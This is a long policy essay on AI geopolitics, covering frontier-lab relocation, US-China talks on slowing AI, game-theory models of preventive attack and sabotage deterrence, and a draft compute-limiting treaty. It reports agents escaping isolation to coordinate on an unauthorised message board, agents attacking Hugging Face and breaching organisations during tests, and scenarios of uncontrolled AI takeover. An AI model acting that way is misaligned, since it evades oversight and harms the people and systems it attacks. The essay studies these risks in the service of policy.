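In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, the policy writer Anton Leicht agrees with Redwood that no country could simply take Anthropic. He wrote just after Hegseth announced the designation, when Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through a single project, while Europe's entire public stock of AI chips was about 57,000. He also doubted that Anthropic would give up an American stock-market listing. It did not, and the share sale and related private placements raised more than $107 billion.

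Leicht thinks public offers like Mieves's do harm. Washington knows Anthropic can't leave, so an offer gives the company no leverage, and Anthropic has to refuse it loudly to avoid looking disloyal. He would prefer allied democracies to attract "a sizeable minority" of American developers' computing power and business over several years. They could offer government contracts, investment from pension funds, faster permits for data centres and lower taxes. He also suggests exemptions from copyright and data-protection rules, so that developers could train models there as freely as in America. Although the plan was inspired by a company that kept its safeguards, it would have governments compete by loosening some of their own rules.

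Leicht argues that the host countries would in return gain tax revenue if AI replaces workers, some influence over the world's supply of computing power, and a way to enforce contracts. For example, if a developer stopped serving Canada, Canada could shut down the developer's data centre there.

The June order shows how limited that last threat might be. If Anthropic had run a large data centre near Toronto, Lutnick's letter would still have applied there, because it covered foreigners everywhere. Canada could have switched off the site, but Anthropic's executives would surely have accepted losing a data centre rather than face criminal charges at home. The threat would work better against a company that broke a contract for commercial reasons. It might also influence Washington if the allies together hosted enough computing power for a shutdown to hurt American customers. Leicht suggests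 that taking a tenth of the world's supply offline could cause serious harm.

Anthropic has been expanding abroad in small steps. In October 2026 it opened a Singapore office and signed a memorandum on AI safety with the government there, but gave no headcount (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). It is backing a European consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin (The News, *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy*). It has also hired Google's former head of data-centre construction to oversee new capacity in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (TechRadar, *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic*).

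Redwood expects even a gradual departure to provoke a backlash. There has been no obvious backlash so far, but any growing multinational opens offices and consultancies, and these leave the company's most valuable assets in America. If Anthropic began training its best models in Norway, we would learn much more about what Washington will tolerate. Leicht's own plan might survive Redwood's objections because it would let the American government limit what could move, but it would give a company little protection from that government.

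### Threatening to leave

Redwood concludes that American AI companies can't use relocation as a bargaining chip. At the national level that is probably right, since a threat persuades nobody if the government can stop the company from carrying it out. American states are in a weaker position because they can't stop a company from moving to another state:

| | From California to Texas | From California to Britain |
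|---|---|---|
| American chips, banks and investors | The company keeps them | The federal government can restrict them |
| Who can block the move | In practice, nobody | The president |
| California's AI safety law | Has no exemption for companies based elsewhere | Has no exemption for companies based elsewhere |
| Federal law | Applies as before | Applies to the company's American sales, staff and assets |

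In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator behind it, replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had asked for amendments, dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theatre and negotiating leverage. Leaving the state would have been easier than leaving the country, but the bill was a market-based rule, so a developer could not have avoided it just by moving.

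Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The warnings may have influenced him, since he noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His stated objection was that the bill applied only to the largest models, regardless of how risky their uses were.

A company's threat to leave can sway a state even if the company probably won't carry it out. Suppose California gains 20 from a law but would lose 500 if the company left. The governor should then drop the law if he thinks there is more than a 4% chance that the company will leave over it.

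A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and no leading developer moved its headquarters out of California in response. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to stay when it settled a dispute with the state's attorney general over its corporate structure. *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies* (Petersen, 2026) describes Anthropic's growth in Massachusetts, but the company kept its head office in San Francisco.

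SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, so this doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were unfounded. Companies also do move between states. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move SpaceX and X to Texas, but he cited a California law about transgender pupils, and he later supported SB 1047.

Companies can also threaten to stop selling in a market, which doesn't require relocating. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might cease operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Europe is too valuable a market for that threat to stay convincing. The Decoder notes that American developers need European revenue to help pay for training and data centres.

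Developers have another argument against tighter regulation that doesn't depend on a credible threat to leave. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its filing that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop AI faster. A government might therefore loosen its rules for fear of a competitor in Beijing, even if it could easily keep Anthropic from moving.

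## The 2026 dispute over slowing down: how Washington and Beijing read each other

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him that weekend, a month before Anthropic warned investors about competitors in less regulated places. President Trump refused because he thought slowing down would let China win. China's government also objected, and its state media called the essay a plan to hold China back.

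### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

The argument had begun in July with a public letter from employees of AI companies. That month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

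Amodei predicted that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He wanted developers to deploy their most advanced models more slowly so that safety testing could catch up. *Китай отговори*, from the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, explains that his plan involved outside evaluators, regulatory standards in democracies and possibly global coordination.

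He also wanted to keep China behind. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and that Washington should therefore keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

These two aims are more compatible than they seem. If China is seven months behind, American developers can spend a few of those months on safety and still be first, and chip controls that widen the gap would give them more time. But Amodei also wrote that slowing down worldwide "will require cooperation with China". He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries kept going, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state-media reprint of an article from China's state-run *Global Times*.

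### Trump's refusal and his conditions

The day after the essay appeared, Trump responded that "whoever wins AI, wins". In a phone call that month to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, he said robots would not take over and called the idea "a hoax". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

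By November Trump sounded more flexible. Just after Democrats won the midterm elections, he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on safeguards. But he opposed rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes his reason: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

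After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that month, he said both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the regulations destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". This was very different from calling the danger a hoax, but he didn't name a rule he would accept.

The two sides of the American argument were worried about different things. Amodei's call followed incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked them to do. If every AI system did what its owner wanted, he would have had much less reason to make it, but Trump's objection would still apply. It might even be stronger, since a country would gain more by being first to build powerful AI that reliably obeys. In the two-bloc model, a government that dismisses the risk of a disaster and is sure its rival will race has no reason to cap.

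### How Beijing read the proposal

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI globally. He said all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development". The state news agency Xinhua reported his remarks in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

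Another state-media report, Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, shows that the question put to Guo combined the calls to slow down with Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. Guo objected to the talk of threats and did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did, but many people took the reply as a rejection of a slowdown.

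A *Global Times* editorial was blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and "packed with containment provisions". On the day Amodei published it, a top Chinese security official had accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Chinese officials were also responding to three American security agencies, which a few days earlier had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models.

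Chinese commentators then told *Global Times* that slowing down and racing were two ways of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American officials wanted to preserve their country's technological dominance, while companies talked about slowing down in order to stop competitors from catching up. "No company will actually slow down," he said. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought the companies needed an excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under China's Commerce Ministry, blamed an American habit of assuming that other countries would do to the United States what it would do to them.

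If slowing and racing both count as containment, it is hard to see what an American developer could do that wouldn't count. But the commentators had a point about chips, because Amodei and the Trump administration both wanted to keep the most advanced ones from China, even though they disagreed about how fast American companies should go. A Chinese laboratory would face a similar shortage whichever side won that argument.

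The chip controls in Amodei's plan were containment, but a slowdown by American companies would not have been, because it would have denied China nothing and given Chinese developers time to catch up. The outside evaluators would also have worked inside American companies, not Chinese ones.

The sociologist Edemilson Paraná (2026) made a more careful version of the Chinese case in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*. He described a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions push China to depend on its own technology, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. China's growing use of domestic chips only partly fits his account, since that effort began before the American controls.

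### What the two governments agreed to discuss

The governments had been planning talks on AI since Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Guo confirmed on 19 May that they would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

Each side took the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent said he didn't think there would be any talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In July, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

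Before Xi came to Washington in late September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet says the dialogue is for exchanging views "on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. In Beijing's account, the leaders also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and said the two countries should not "guard against each other".

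As Xi flew home, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also suggested it would not share much, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

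Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times. Xinhua's account was less specific, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

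| Subject | What the governments have agreed or discussed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | A direct channel for alerting each other | Which incidents count, and what each side must reveal |
| Testing before release | An exchange of methods, which Bessent expects | Whether either side must test anything |
| Military decisions | Human involvement, according to Bessent | A written text, and what counts as a "major" action |
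| Size and capability of models | No limit | Everything |
| Chips | No change to American controls | Everything |

The incident channel could be useful even between rivals. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese banks, Beijing would want to know quickly whether the US government had sent them. A call from Washington admitting that a company had lost control of them could prevent retaliation, provided Beijing believed it. But the Americans would have to admit an embarrassing failure within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what either side would have to report.

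The military understanding is weaker than one the two countries already had. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons but appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Having an officer approve each strike may not make anyone safer if the officer has only ten seconds to decide.

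Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That helps explain why the two governments could reach it, since keeping humans in charge of missiles doesn't require either government to train smaller models or give up chips. The competition continued that week. The Commerce Department announced its new chip rule on the Monday (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026), and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

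### The case against regulating first

The American refusal to slow down rests on a more general argument, that a country can't regulate AI because its rival won't. The argument has four premises:

1. Rules slow AI development appreciably.
2. The rival is unregulated.
3. A lead in AI lasts.
4. A lead makes a country more secure.

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, attacks this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind it, which leads governments to give up safety rules in the hope that dominance in AI will make them secure. His title alludes to mutually assured destruction because he thinks countries that deregulate out of fear of one another will all be less safe.

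### How much would rules slow developers down?

Abiri argues that good regulation can speed companies up, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He points out that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry and helped create Tesla and BYD. These examples show that an industry can thrive under strict rules, but not how many months a particular rule would delay an AI developer.

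How much a rule shrinks the American lead depends on what it delays. Suppose the government holds back the release of every new model for two months, about the longest review the proposed AI Security Act would allow. A developer can train its next model while it waits, so the delays don't accumulate. If American developers start seven months ahead and Chinese developers face no such wait, the American lead in released models will fall to five months and stay there.

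A rule that slowed research itself would set the United States back further the longer it lasted. If American progress slowed by 10% and China's didn't, a seven-month lead would disappear in 70 months, or nearly six years. That is a long time in AI, but a government that expects the decisive advances in the 2030s might still worry about losing the lead.

Outside evaluators should therefore slow American developers only a little, unless the evaluators often order a halt. Coordinating the pace of development is meant to slow it, so the first premise holds for that part of Amodei's plan.

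### Is China unregulated?

Trump falsely told CBS, "China has no guardrails, by the way." China requires companies to register generative AI services before the public can use them, a requirement that American federal law does not have.

A narrower version of Trump's claim is true. China's rules mostly govern the content AI services provide to the public, and a laboratory can train a model of any size without permission. Chinese standards officials warned in a September 2025 framework that people could lose control of advanced AI, but companies don't have to follow the framework. Vesti.bg notes that Beijing treats control at home and competition abroad as separate matters and is reluctant to accept outside limits.

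But the United States doesn't cap training either. A Chinese official could reasonably argue that China can't slow its laboratories while American ones are free to race, and that would describe American law more accurately than Trump described Chinese law.

Trump gave a different account in a September interview with Fox News, saying "President Xi is the guardrail," according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. That is exaggerated too, but Chinese officials did stop the Manus sale with a one-sentence order and no appeal. A government with that much power might hold its companies to an agreed limit more easily than Washington could, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had.

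### How long does a lead last?

Estimates of the American lead differ widely. Bessent told a *Wall Street Journal* event in April that it was three to six months, while dismissing a suggestion that China was catching up fast. Trump said in September that it was at least a year and perhaps two. Epoch AI's estimate, an average of seven months since 2023, is more reliable than either because it is based on the release dates of models with similar abilities.

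Abiri relies on scores instead. He writes that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up permanent safety for an advantage that vanishes in months. *Global Times* cites a newer figure, 2.7%, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as evidence that the gap has narrowed. If the two figures are comparable, though, the gap has widened slightly from Abiri's 2%.

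The percentage gap between two AI test scores is also a poor guide to how long it will take to close, because the last few points may be the hardest to gain. A runner who is behind by 2.7% of a marathon needs about six minutes to cover that distance at an ordinary pace, but would need far longer if it were up a cliff.

Abiri is right that no single advantage lasts long. If China matches each American model after seven months, the United States can't keep any one ability to itself for a year. But American developers have kept releasing better models, so the lead has lasted for three years. Someone who favours racing could accept all of Abiri's figures and reply that such a lead is worth having as long as American developers keep improving their models.

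The more ambitious hope is that a short lead will become permanent, perhaps because AI takes over AI research and the leader's models improve faster and faster. We can't tell from the record so far whether this will happen. If it does, a seven-month lead could be decisive, but the leading country would be handing its research to systems it may not be able to control.

### Does a lead make a country safer?

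Bessent argues that it does. He told CNBC that frontier American laboratories were "the best defense" against Chinese models. His argument has some merit. In May, according to The Daily Signal, the Treasury was helping the 11 largest banks fix weaknesses in their systems as models like Anthropic's Mythos got better at finding them, and it planned to help smaller banks next. If China will have a similar model in seven months, a bank that repairs its software in five will be ready in time.

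The lead helps here only because the banks use the time to repair their software. A bank that takes a year to do so will be exposed for five months, and an American company that rushes out an unsafe model could expose it sooner. Requiring developers to give defenders early access would use the lead better than removing rules to extend it by a few weeks.

Bessent also claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. But the attack on Hugging Face, which is based in New York, came from agents built by OpenAI, an American company, so a lead over China did not protect against it.

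Abiri goes further and thinks deregulation harms security at every stage. He argues that it gives adversaries tools for information warfare in the near term, makes biological weapons easier to build later, and in the long run guarantees that somebody deploys AI that people can't control. "Guarantees" is too strong, since developers can take precautions that no law requires. But he is right that the abilities a government hopes to gain by racing can reach its enemies through theft, distillation or a published model, a risk Bessent's argument leaves out.

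### Do limits favour the side that is behind?

The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that specialises in nuclear deterrence, takes the opposite view, arguing that limits favour whichever side is behind.

A fixed ceiling on AI capability would erase the American lead. If both countries agreed in January not to build anything better than the best existing American model, China would catch up in August. But if both agreed to develop AI at half speed, the United States would stay just as far ahead in capability, and China would need 14 months instead of seven to match the latest American model. A country worried about losing its lead should therefore prefer a slower pace to a fixed ceiling.

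China's hostility to the plan in Amodei's essay is surprising if, as the institute argues, limits favour the country that is behind, and China is behind. Chinese officials may not expect China to be behind for long. They may also have objected because Amodei wanted China to help slow AI down while it remained short of the best chips, which would have denied it much of the benefit a limit normally gives the side that is behind. China might still accept a plan that eased the chip controls in return for its help.

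## From fear of a rival's lead to sabotage, preventive attack or verified limits

If the United States and China can't agree on terms for slowing down, the one that expects to lose the race might try to stop the other by force. So far, such attacks appear only in proposals, models and scenarios. No government is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to keep it from taking the lead, and no known treaty limits how capable an AI a country may build.

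### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why they sometimes can't. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but nobody can make it honour them once it is stronger. A state in relative decline may foresee this and fight while its odds are still good, even if it understands its rival perfectly.

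A simplified version with two periods shows when that happens. Each period brings a prize worth 1, such as control of a disputed region. The winner of a war today keeps the prize in both periods. The declining state would win today with probability p and later with probability q, and a war costs it c. Its choices are worth:

- attack today: 2p − c
- wait: 1 + q − c

The 1 is all of today's prize, the most the rising state can concede to prevent an attack. Later, the rising state will offer only q − c, which is what the declining state could get by fighting. Attacking is therefore better for the declining state if 2p − q exceeds 1.

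Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, because the rival will soon have far better AI. Then 2p − q is 1.3, and the declining state attacks even though its rival has offered everything there is to offer today.

Higher losses from fighting today can remove the incentive to attack. If those losses are 0.5 today but only 0.1 later, attacking is worth 1.1 and waiting 1.2. A verified cap on the rival's AI can also remove the incentive. If the cap keeps q at 0.6, attacking and waiting are both worth 1.6 − c, so the declining state gains nothing by attacking, and a slightly stricter cap would make waiting better. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't always avert war by limiting their own future strength, as some have done by accepting demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. With AI, one obstacle is that the declining state acts on the q it expects, so a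 cap it can't verify does nothing to reassure it.

In the model, a state with even odds today never attacks, however far it expects to fall behind, because 2 × 0.5 − q can't exceed 1. The state with the most reason to attack is ahead and expects to lose its lead.

In Powell's own model, two states bargain indefinitely, and one fights if its coming loss of power is large enough relative to the damage from war. A state that cares about the future almost as much as the present fights when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the coming drop in its chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. A drop of more than 25 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, but no drop is large enough if war would destroy half. The drop also has to come quickly, because a slow one lets the two sides adjust their bargain as they go.

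### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to make the threat of attack a source of stability. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works in four steps:

1. A state considers a project to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival whatever happens. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dictate terms to everyone else.
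3. The rivals threaten to disrupt the project, beginning with spying and covert interference and moving up, if they must, to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.
4. The state expects this, so it gives up the project or lets its rivals inspect it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in roughly this position because large data centres are hard to protect. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

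They don't expect the standoff to stay stable on its own, though, so they want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want inspections that distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

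They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, and nobody could check who had stopped. They also reject an all-out American project because satellites would spot it and China would not wait for the United States to finish.

Game theory partly supports deterrence by sabotage. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs about states that choose to grow stronger, for example by starting a weapons programme. If rivals could clearly see a state make this choice, they would attack it. The state knows this, so it holds back and peace lasts. War requires uncertainty about whether the state has started. Deterrence by sabotage should therefore work best when projects are easy to see, and it could be dangerous when they aren't.

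### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the recommendation's two assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and put survival first. They conclude that if both are true, racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

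A race to superintelligence could start a war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack first and may hope to keep the attack limited. The United States could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then it wouldn't need to race them. It could try to hide the project, but data centres that large are hard to hide. China might also hold back if the race were so close that it still expected to win, but then the United States would have no lead that would give it time for safety work. Keeping the work from Chinese spies would give Beijing more reason to attack, but the United States would gain little if they could steal it.

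A race could also end with an AI that nobody controls. An AI that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe if it pursued its own aims. A decisive advantage would probably require a sudden jump in ability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the AI.

Even an obedient superintelligence would be dangerous to the country that built it. The few people controlling it could use it against their fellow citizens as easily as against China, and nobody could be sure of stopping them. Katzke and Futerman think winning the race might therefore end American democracy, which the victory was supposed to protect.

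Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt in the two-bloc model. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table seems to print each pair of payoffs in reverse, so the order given here is the one their argument requires.) With these payoffs, a state holds back if it thinks the other is more than one in nine likely to do the same, compared with two in three in the original two-bloc model. That is why they think imperfect verification would be good enough.

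The threshold is low because they chose values as far apart as 10 and 2. A government that expected its AI to obey and its rivals not to attack might value winning alone at 12, and it would then race regardless of what it believed about the other side. The danger to democracy might not restrain it either, since the leaders who decide to race may be the ones who would hold the power.

A government may build superintelligence even if it fears losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If that government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds the superintelligence.

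One model from RAND, an American policy institute, weighs the benefits of being first against dangers such as war and uncontrolled AI, and suggests that states will still have reason to speed up. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time, including misalignment and misuse, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

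### Who would attack, and what would reassure them?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks, is unlikely. They judge that a state is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

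The two-period model supports the same conclusion. A state with a monopoly might have a 90% chance of winning today (p) and a 50% chance once its rival catches up (q). Then 2p − q is 1.3, so it attacks. A state that is level with its rival today and fears falling behind does not attack. If the United States reached AGI first, it might therefore be more tempted to attack China's project than China had been to attack America's.

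The newsletter Import AI concludes from a later version of this work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that leaders may be more likely to attack if they believe AI could become very powerful. Explaining this possibility to them could therefore increase the risk, even though it seems obviously right to do so.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure a rival that feared a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in everything and keep it that way indefinitely. They aren't sure that AI could provide one, but think that fear of one could be enough to cause an attack. They see two main difficulties:

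- A promise made today has to bind a much more powerful country later. A damaged reputation would hurt the United States now, but it might not matter to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.
- Governments change. A president might mean every word and have a successor who doesn't.

Spending money to show good intentions wouldn't prove much, because an aggressive government would also pay to avoid being attacked before it became too strong to stop. Patell and Guest see more promise in putting valuable assets in escrow, to be forfeited if the United States broke its word, though nobody has tried this on a scale close to what would be necessary.

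More ambitiously, American developers could build AI that refuses to help destroy another country's independence, even on the US government's orders. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and Beijing would have trouble checking whether a model would refuse. An AI that did whatever the current president wanted would make matters worse, because it could carry out an attack that the previous president had ruled out.

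But partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose that p is 0.8 and that q is also 0.8 unless the United States gains a decisive advantage and uses it, in which case q falls to 0.3. With equal war costs, the rival attacks only if it puts the chance of that outcome above 40%. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States will get it and a 70% chance that the United States will use it, the combined chance is about 45%, so it attacks. If American promises lowered the last figure to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 32% and the rival would wait.

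Most of these arguments would survive if every AI system did what its owner wanted:

| | Steps that need misalignment | Steps that need only fear of a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A state loses control of its AI and endangers everyone | A state keeps control and dominates; its rivals threaten sabotage |
| Katzke and Futerman | The winner loses control of its own AI | Rivals attack before the project is finished |
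| Burdette and Demelash | None | A state fights to keep or prevent a monopoly |
| Patell and Guest | None | A rival fears for its independence and attacks |

The danger to democracy that Katzke and Futerman describe requires neither, because it would come from a country's own leaders using an AI that obeyed them.

### Four doubts about deterrence and preventive war

There may be no obvious moment when an AI project becomes a bid for domination, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. A government could attack an ordinary business by striking too soon, or lose its chance to stop a rival by waiting too long. Even a ban on AI that automates AI research would leave some companies unsure what it covered, because they say AI already writes much of their code.

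*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the period in which nobody knows what the other side has. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes developers cut corners. Powell's model gives another reason to doubt Kreps's view, since a faster race could bring the kind of sudden shift in power that leads to war.

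**Hidden projects.** To be sure it was safe, a rival would have to know that America's known AI systems were harmless and that America had no secret ones. Patell and Guest point out that ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. A false suspicion can also lead to war, as it did in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

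**Nuclear deterrence.** James Fearon, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI won't let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. The attacker couldn't rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion, so q falls less than its leaders fear and war stays expensive. But Karl Mueller argues in another chapter that leaders act on what they believe, so one who wrongly thought his deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

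Sabotage may also look like a way to avoid the cost of war. In the earlier example, waiting was better because attacking today had a cost of 0.5. If a covert operation had a cost of only 0.1, attacking today would be worth 1.5, compared with 1.2 for waiting. That assumes the operation settles the contest, which it probably wouldn't. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage is likely to slow AI down rather than stop it permanently, so the saboteur might have to keep attacking, with a risk of military escalation. And if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

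According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares their doubts has little reason to attack an American project, but it also has little reason to threaten one, so the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues describe might not exist.

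Some people would rather make countries harder to hurt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter conflict by making America's AI industry more resilient without slowing it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If resilience lets a country survive falling behind, it raises q and weakens the case for attacking, even if the race continues.

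### A treaty that limits training

A treaty could keep q high by limiting what both sides may build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. It would sort training runs by the number of calculations they use:

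- Below 10^22, developers could do as they liked.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^24, training would be illegal.

The treaty would set a low limit on computing. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that amount. People could keep using existing models.

To check that nobody was cheating, member governments would first find existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections. They would then track new chips as they left the factory. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. The American chip rule of November 2026 begins at about 750 H100 chips.

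The 16-chip limit works better against very large runs than against medium-sized ones. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 calculations, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. Finding old chips matters even more, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 could finish an illegal run of 10^24 calculations in about three days, and smugglers may have taken many times that number of chips into China in 2024 alone.

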